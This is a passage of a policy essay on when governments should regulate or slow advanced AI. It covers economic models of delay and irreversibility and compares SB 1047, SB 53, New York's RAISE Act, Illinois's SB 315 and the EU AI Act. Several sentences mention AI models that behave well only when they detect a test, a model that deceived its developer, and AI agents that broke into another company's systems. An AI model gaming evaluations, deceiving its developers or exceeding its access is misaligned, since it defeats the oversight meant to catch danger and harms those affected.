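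In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is essential but worry that too high a standard will lead governments to systematically neglect risks that are new or hard to study. They recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation, and they cite an article from Andreessen's firm titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. A company's interest in delay doesn't make its request for evidence wrong, and some early warnings were false. But a company that controls access to its models also controls much of the evidence, so it should not be able to use a shortage of evidence to avoid regulation.

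The two groups' views are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues think AI regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to generate evidence. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, on whether the greater danger is weak evidence or excessive demands for evidence. Both positions support at least light-touch oversight, which costs relatively little and would help settle whether anything stricter is necessary.

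Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an announcement of the *Science* article, adds that governments should help researchers form a scientific consensus, including about what remains uncertain. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference lead this effort. Researchers are unlikely to agree soon on the exact probability of catastrophe, but they might more easily agree on whether it is above or below 1 percent, which would be enough for some decisions.

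Until 2023, White House guidance suggested that American regulators consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has drawbacks too. Waiting is most attractive when useful information will arrive before the harm. For AI, some of the most important information comes from safety tests, but passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can detect that it is being tested.

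Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and all the safe ones pass a safety test. If the test catches 90 of the dangerous models, 910 models pass, of which 10, or 1.1 percent, are dangerous. If it catches only 30, because the others behave well whenever they detect a test, 970 pass, of which 70, or 7.2 percent, are dangerous. If these percentages are used as p in the payoff table, a pass on the test that catches 90 would justify having no rules, while a pass on the test that catches 30 would justify light rules.

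Sunstein suggested in 2003 that governments match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This is sensible for most hazards, but it assumes that evidence accumulates before the worst happens. If no smaller accidents came first, a catastrophe could happen while governments were still funding research.

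Matching the response to the evidence alone also leaves out the stakes. In the payoff table, light rules are justified once the evidence puts p above 1.4 percent, but strict rules only once it puts p above 56 percent. Both thresholds fall as the possible harm grows. A single standard of proof for an incident-reporting duty and a ban would be too high for the duty or too low for the ban.

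## Economic models of when to slow a risky technology

A government that does not know how dangerous a technology is can choose a policy now or wait until it knows more. Economists have studied the option value of waiting since the 1970s, at first for land and natural resources. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects that permanently destroy a natural area. They concluded, according to a summary by the Maxwell School at Syracuse University, that society should proceed more slowly with such projects when it is unsure what the area will be worth in future. Claude Henry published a paper on the same problem that year and called the result the irreversibility effect.

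### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system would bring a country $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does $60 billion of harm in the second period and brings no benefit then. Everyone will find out which it is before the second period begins. These are the expected results of each choice:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
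|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | $6 billion |
| Wait one period | 0.8 × 10 | $8 billion |
| Release now, and withdraw it if dangerous | 10 + 0.8 × 10 | $18 billion |

Waiting is better than an irreversible release, even though the release has a positive expected value. But if the country could withdraw the system, it should release it immediately. The whole $8 billion value of waiting comes from learning. If nobody learned anything in the meantime, the country would expect to lose $4 billion by releasing the system in the second period (8 − 12), so it would never release it and would get nothing.

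*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds widely but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

A delay can also cause irreversible losses, because researchers may emigrate or a foreign company may take over the market while the country waits. If q is the chance that the country loses the technology's benefits for good, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − q), and releasing now is better once q exceeds 25 percent. If the system is a medical tool, some patients will die during the delay, and the first-period benefits include the value of saving their lives. If those benefits exceed $12 billion, immediate release is better even if q is zero.

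Winter and Bullock say in *Radical Optionality* that the case for keeping options open is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who believes transformative AI is possible. Keeping options open still requires judging which losses would be permanent.

### Jones: growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. If it is worth starting at all, society should stop when

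v(c) = g / δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c. For the United States today Jones puts v(c) at about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

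How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
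|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. With γ at 1, doubling one of them changes the result from running the AI for forty years to not running it at all, so the model should not be read as a recommendation.

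Rich and poor people would also disagree about the same risk. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, someone with average American consumption would want to stop the AI at once, but someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for about five years. Poorer countries may therefore have good reason to accept risks that richer ones reject.

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

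| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, the benefit anyone can get from consumption is limited, so even infinite consumption is worth little more than 10 percent growth. The benefit of longer lives has no such limit, and it offsets extinction risk directly because both are measured in lives. With γ at 2, most of the 1.6 to 35 percent range that Bates discussed is too dangerous if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

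Giving more weight to the future makes the health assumption matter even more. In one version with infinite consumption and γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without the health gain, but rises from 30 to 91 percent with it because many future generations would also live longer. Jones points out that the model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

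The high figures for longer lives also aren't evidence against a pause, because the second model compares using AI with never using it. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent, a year's delay would cause extra deaths equal to about 0.5 percent of the population. If only deaths among people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. *The AI Dilemma*, an online post for effective altruists with almost the same title as Jones's paper, added optional pauses to Jones's model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author reported that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

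Jones also leaves out spending on safety. He values a life at about $10 million, so lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $10,000 a person.

According to a Markus Academy (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, AI differs from nuclear technology because it combines a risk of extinction with enormous potential benefits. If he is right, it would take a larger risk to justify stopping AI than stopping reactors.

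### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting to learn

Unlike Jones's models, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about the risk simply because time passes. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back.

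In the version they use for their numerical example, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the lasting loss if the sector gets stuck, including the old technology's output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Here d is damage as a multiple of output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

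Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming and assume that, if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. They also assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. With the new technology growing at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

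If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes a permanent disaster worse, because damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly only when damage is large. In sectors where damage would be smaller than the technology's output, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

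The length of both delays depends heavily on the chosen numbers. With a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that grows at 3.8 percent a year hardly shrinks in present value, so a permanent loss counts as 500 times the first year's loss. With growth of 2.6 percent, it would count as about 71 times. The new technology also starts with no advantage in the example, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. If it started out 50 percent better and grew at 2.6 percent, the same equation would give full adoption after about 29 years.

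Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms in low-risk sectors are free to decide when to adopt, while those in high-risk sectors wait until a disaster looks unlikely. They compare this with the EU AI Act, whose rules depend on how a system will be used.

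### Gans: learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions whether waiting to adopt AI reveals much about its harms. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that adopts AI, so it rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

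Suppose AI brings a benefit b of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage d of 30. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 10/30, or 33 percent. If people can learn from using AI and can also withdraw it, full adoption is worthwhile when

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

where β is the weight on the second period. With β at 0.9, the threshold is 49 percent. At a 40 percent chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 2 in the first period (10 − 12) but gains 5.4 from being able to continue if AI turns out to be safe (0.9 × 0.6 × 10). The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 90 percent, but its own payoffs give a plus.

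Gans also considers learning by study, in which laboratories may discover the harm whether or not anyone adopts AI. The table shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption. "Optimists" here are people who would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more:

| How people learn | AI can be withdrawn | AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
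| By study | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

In the same example, his payoffs imply partial adoption if society cannot withdraw AI. At a 30 percent chance of harm, society should adopt AI at 59 percent of full scale instead of all at once. At a 35 percent chance, it should adopt at 46 percent of full scale instead of not at all, because what it learns is worth the expected loss.

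The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI. Extinction is different because society could not withdraw a system that had already caused it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even indirect evidence of this risk typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real. Gans's case for speed therefore suits chatbots in schools better than the most dangerous frontier models. He says recent concerns are mostly about harms with precedents.

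His policy advice is also more cautious than his model. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. In the model, a trial covering 5 percent of the economy has only a 5 percent chance of revealing a harm, so this advice makes sense only if real trials are more informative. They probably are for many harms, because a trial in a few schools could reveal a problem that affects all schools. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that companies facing rapid technical progress can have a similar reason to run pilots before committing.

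In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They assume that expanding a technology is irreversible and that its developer may know more than the regulator and gain more from success than society does. Their solution is for the regulator to cap how far the technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as it learns. The cap restrains a developer that wants to go too fast, but still lets a developer go more slowly and keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

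They prove that this speed limit gives the best guarantee, whatever the developer might know or want. Unlike maximin, it isn't based on the worst case for the technology, so the regulator still has to estimate how dangerous the technology is. The proof also doesn't establish whether the right limit for AI is high or low.

### Rivals

Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans all leave out rival countries. In the two-period example, suppose a rival will release the same system anyway and its harm would affect both countries. Releasing now is still worth $6 billion, but waiting is worth −$4 billion, because a country that waits suffers the same harm and loses the first-period benefit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes, in a model of a race, that when a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, the harm cancels out and does nothing to slow the race.

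If the rival waits, though, waiting is again worth $8 billion and releasing only $6 billion. Each country would therefore wait if it were sure the other would, much as Amodei and Hassabis say of their companies. If being first brought an extra gain of more than $2 billion, each country would do better to release even if the other waited, which would produce the prisoner's dilemma that Russell describes.

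In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) sets the leading country's deadline at the point when a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. It also expects the most dangerous stage of development to take 18 months at full speed. Together, these give the leader 30 months to finish that stage, during which it must also keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI to roughly 1 percent.

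Without protection, the final model would exceed that limit by a factor of 57, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Even if a lab put all its computing power into this research, it would need at least 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least

17.2 / 30 ≈ 57 percent

as productive as Li Gan assumes. One of the paper's policies does safety research first and then repeats the normal course of development. At the lowest productivity for which it works, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and costs 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Growth in computing power keeps the cost down. A lab that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

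The comparison appears to strongly favour slowing down, but the 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, used as an input to the model. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than the model assumes, no policy can both limit the risk and preserve the country's lead.

### Adding a government that overreacts

The regulators in these models may know little, but they respond sensibly to what they learn. None of the models includes the frightened, overreacting government that the "Chernobyl moment" argument is about. Adding one could strengthen the case for either speed or caution, depending on what triggers the overreaction.

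In the panic version, the danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. In the two-period example, q could be the chance that the government keeps the pause even after learning that AI is safe. If that chance is above 25 percent, releasing now is better, even though waiting would be better under a government that could be trusted to lift the pause.

In the accident version, the government bans AI after a minor accident, even if the technology is safe overall. To include this, suppose that the second period stands for the long run and safe AI is worth $100 billion in it. The country can withdraw a dangerous system, and the chance of a minor accident is 30 percent after a hasty release but only 10 percent after a period of testing. The expected results, in billions of dollars, are:

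| Government | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Responds sensibly | 10 + 80 = 90 | 80 |
| Bans AI after a minor accident | 10 + 80 × 0.7 = 66 | 80 × 0.9 = 72 |

An industry that expects the government to ban its technology after a minor accident should want testing before release, as the Just Security article argues. Nobody has estimated how likely such a ban is, or how likely a pause is to outlast its purpose. Italy's brief block on ChatGPT and the long American delay over food irradiation show only that restrictions vary in length.

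Overreaction would also reduce what society gains by learning from AI's use, though perhaps not by enough to change the decision about adoption. In the example based on Gans's model, where the chance of harm is 40 percent, full adoption is still worthwhile unless the government would wrongly ban safe AI more than 63 percent of the time.

Fear of overreaction could slow investment before any rule exists. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that investment is especially sensitive to risk when companies can delay it but cannot recover the money once spent. A company that expects sudden bans has good reason to postpone building a data centre. It also has a reason to hide small accidents, and if companies do that, society learns less from using AI.

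## AI laws written before any large accident

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules for advanced AI without waiting for a disaster. According to the panic version of the argument, such rules will be burdensome. That prediction can be checked against what these laws require, whom they cover and how they changed before enforcement.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

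The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It targeted weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes committed by a model without close human supervision. The last two counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

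Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

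SB 1047 therefore went beyond light-touch oversight, although developers would not have needed a licence. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, defended acting early. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, supported the bill.

Opponents called the harms speculative. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as misinformation and discrimination. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as the industry's global hub at tremendous risk (CalChamber, 2024). Nobody can check that claim, because the bill never took effect.

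Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. But in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that small specialized models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it did something basic.

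Newsom's complaint about size probably wasn't decisive. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a law that also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, and adds a test of the developer's revenue. The main difference was that the new law required much less of developers.

### A narrower law in California

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a framework, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch". The law has been in effect since January 2026.

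Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no standard for the plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it.

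Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed both the Attorney General's power to change who is covered and whistleblower protection for contractors. Trade associations still objected that $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold, was too much for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected that the law could discourage innovation by leaving it unclear who is responsible when another company modifies a model.

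SB 53 also narrows which incidents developers must report to the state. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, if it clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, the developer must report either event only if it results in death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, might therefore not qualify unless officials decided that the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

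This is a loss for supporters of the accident version, who want officials to hear about small failures before a large one happens. The analysis says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and does not suggest that near misses had proved uninformative.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

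The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says lawmakers also adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers but left the core transparency duties largely intact. The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result narrower and less punitive than the original, but still one of the most consequential state laws on AI safety. Both descriptions are fair, since no state had regulated frontier models before September 2025.

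Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, copies most of California's definitions but requires an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state requires one, though *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York's law requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

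| Law | Who bears the main duties | Independent audits | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Yearly from 2026 | 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | None | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Same as SB 53 | Accounts differ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
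| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois audit is less strict than it sounds. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan. A company could follow its plan and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an association of technology executives, raised the opposite concern, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards to guide them. Both criticisms can be right, because an audit with no agreed standard can be burdensome and still reveal little.

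From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The statement lists names, addresses and major owners, and the company does not have to prove that anything is safe. The requirement may still interest people who fear regulatory creep, because it has the form of a permit and a later legislature could add conditions to it.

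SB 315 is also an imperfect test of the panic version, because its supporters did not rely only on forecasts. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility and a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired. These events were much smaller than the feared catastrophes, but California's legislators had no such examples to cite in 2024. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

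### The European Union's AI Act

Europe's law is much broader than the American ones and carries larger fines. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty in New York or Illinois.

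These duties are the best European evidence for the panic version of the argument. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added most of these duties after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although no AI disaster had occurred in between. But they were partly responding to the technology's spread, since hundreds of millions of people would soon use ChatGPT. The duties on copyright and documentation also have little to do with catastrophe.

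More than 150 European executives warned in an open letter in June 2023 that the draft EU AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and drive innovative companies abroad. Developers' duties under the act began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

The Act's other large group of rules covers "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or operates in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed these rules, moving the deadline for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and giving systems built into regulated products until August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards companies would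 have to follow were unfinished.

White & Case advises businesses that the postponement does not materially reduce the work they will have to do. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff about AI, extended easier terms to more medium-sized companies and narrowed the definition of a safety component. But it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers.

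The rules that the Omnibus delays mostly concern discrimination, product safety and access to services, where harm is already documented. It does not delay the systemic-risk duties, which are the rules most closely tied to the fear of catastrophe, so it is not proof that Europe has reconsidered that fear.

### What the laws have cost

Most cost figures are forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, predicted that the EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost estimate, replied that the think tank had misread their figures. They were debating the Act's first draft and its rules for high-risk systems, so neither side measured what developers of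 general-purpose AI now pay.

Claims that compliance costs little also come from interested parties. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the extra cost is small, at least for those companies. But a company in that position gains if its competitors have to match its spending, so its statement alone isn't enough to show that the cost is low.

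No one appears to have independently measured what any of these laws has cost. SB 53 is less than a year old, the New York law has not yet taken effect, and the main duties under the Illinois law are more than a year away. California's first official summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, will count incidents but will not measure costs. The closest measurement is the study of phone apps after Europe's data protection law, but that law covered millions of small developers, while the American AI laws cover a handful of very large ones.

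Evidence of withheld products is also weak. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new image-processing model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta's dispute at the time was mainly with data protection regulators over training on people's posts, so the case supports a general complaint about European regulation more than one about the AI Act. The only evidence for Meta's motive is also its own explanation.

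Moving a head office would do little to free a company from these laws. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois uses a similar test. To avoid either law, a company would have to stop serving customers in that state. Lawmakers told Dougherty that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, a large share to give up to avoid publishing a safety plan. Companies could move research or hiring elsewhere in protest, but the laws would still apply to them.

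### Did large developers want these laws?

Andreessen and Whitley both claim that established companies stoke fear to obtain rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. The argument is partly sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 10 percent.

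The American laws exempt the second company from their main duties. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a short description of it and report critical incidents, but it needs no safety plan and, in Illinois, no audit. The exemption depends on revenue, which includes that of affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors, so a startup partly owned by a technology giant could count as large and lose the exemption.

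The companies' positions on SB 1047 also fit poorly with the claim that established AI companies designed it to protect themselves. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a newcomer at the time, supported it.

Some AI companies became more supportive as the laws became milder. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. But several trade associations opposed SB 53 or demanded amendments. A political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president also set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

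Critics of SB 53 made the request that would have hurt small developers most. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected to the law's exemption for smaller companies and asked legislators to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with modest resources, as an example. Their point about safety is reasonable, and Newsom had made it himself, but removing the exemption would also have extended the law's main duties to American startups.

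The American laws therefore give little support to the claim that companies used fear to burden small rivals. Europe's law gives it somewhat more, because the 10²⁵ threshold has no revenue test and a small company that trains a large model can face the full set of duties. The American record more clearly shows companies and their associations lobbying until the laws required roughly what the leading developers already did, after which several companies supported them. If this is regulatory capture, it produces rules that are too weak, which is the opposite of what Andreessen fears.

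### Washington against the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then threatened, in its AI Action Plan, to act against states whose rules it considered burdensome, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition.

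Companies reasonably argue for a single national law, since fifty sets of reporting deadlines and definitions would be expensive to follow and would add little safety. But pre-empting state laws without a federal replacement would remove the rules altogether. California and Illinois have prepared for a federal law by allowing companies to meet an equivalent or stricter national standard instead. Illinois accepts a national standard only if it also requires independent audits.

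The states have also reduced the problem themselves by copying each other's laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how New York rewrote its test for covered models to match California's. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create a de facto national direction. New York lawmakers may have cut the penalties to match California, to placate companies or to avoid a fight with Washington, so the cuts don't necessarily mean they considered the original bill an overreaction.

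### Stricter or looser over time

The two American bills whose text can be traced from early draft to signed law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both became looser. SB 315 can't be compared this way because it began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. An earlier proposal from its House sponsor, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, already included audits and covered large chatbot providers, which SB 315 leaves out. In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models became stricter between the first draft and enforcement, while the rules for high-risk systems were mostly loosened or delayed.

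This is evidence against the third step of the argument, that governments respond to fear with heavy rules. In the American states that went furthest, years of warnings about catastrophe led to disclosure requirements, with penalties that a large developer could pay out of a day's revenue. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. A different governor might have signed it, giving California a law that could block a release.

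Nor does loosening a law make it the right size. Suppose a law like SB 53 costs ten companies $5 million a year each and removes 5 percent of the risk of an accident. (Both figures are invented.) If the accident would cost $1 billion, the law's own threshold, it would have to be certain to happen every year for the law to break even:

50 million / (0.05 × 1 billion) = 100 percent

If an accident would cost a trillion dollars, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent is enough to justify spending up to $1 billion a year to prevent it. So even a very light law, or one that legislators have weakened several times, can be an overreaction if the danger is modest and far too weak if it is grave.

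The laws could also become stricter later. They establish definitions, reporting channels and responsible officials, so a legislature that wanted stricter rules after an accident would only need to raise the penalties or add a condition for release. Supporters of the accident version would call this preparation, since officials could act on existing reports instead of improvising, while supporters of the panic version would see it as the way a modest law becomes a burdensome one. Wisor already wants outside evaluators to help judge when a model is ready for release, and Didech has named medical care and education as areas that may need rules next.

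## Government responses to the AI incidents of 2026

State legislators and the European Union wrote their AI laws without a particular disaster to respond to, but in the summer of 2026 officials faced two specific events. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models because officials feared how people might use them, and in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Neither was a Chernobyl moment, since nobody died and the known damage was small. But the two cases offer a first look at how governments respond when they fear an AI danger, in June before any harm had occurred and in July after a small amount had.

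### The June order against Anthropic

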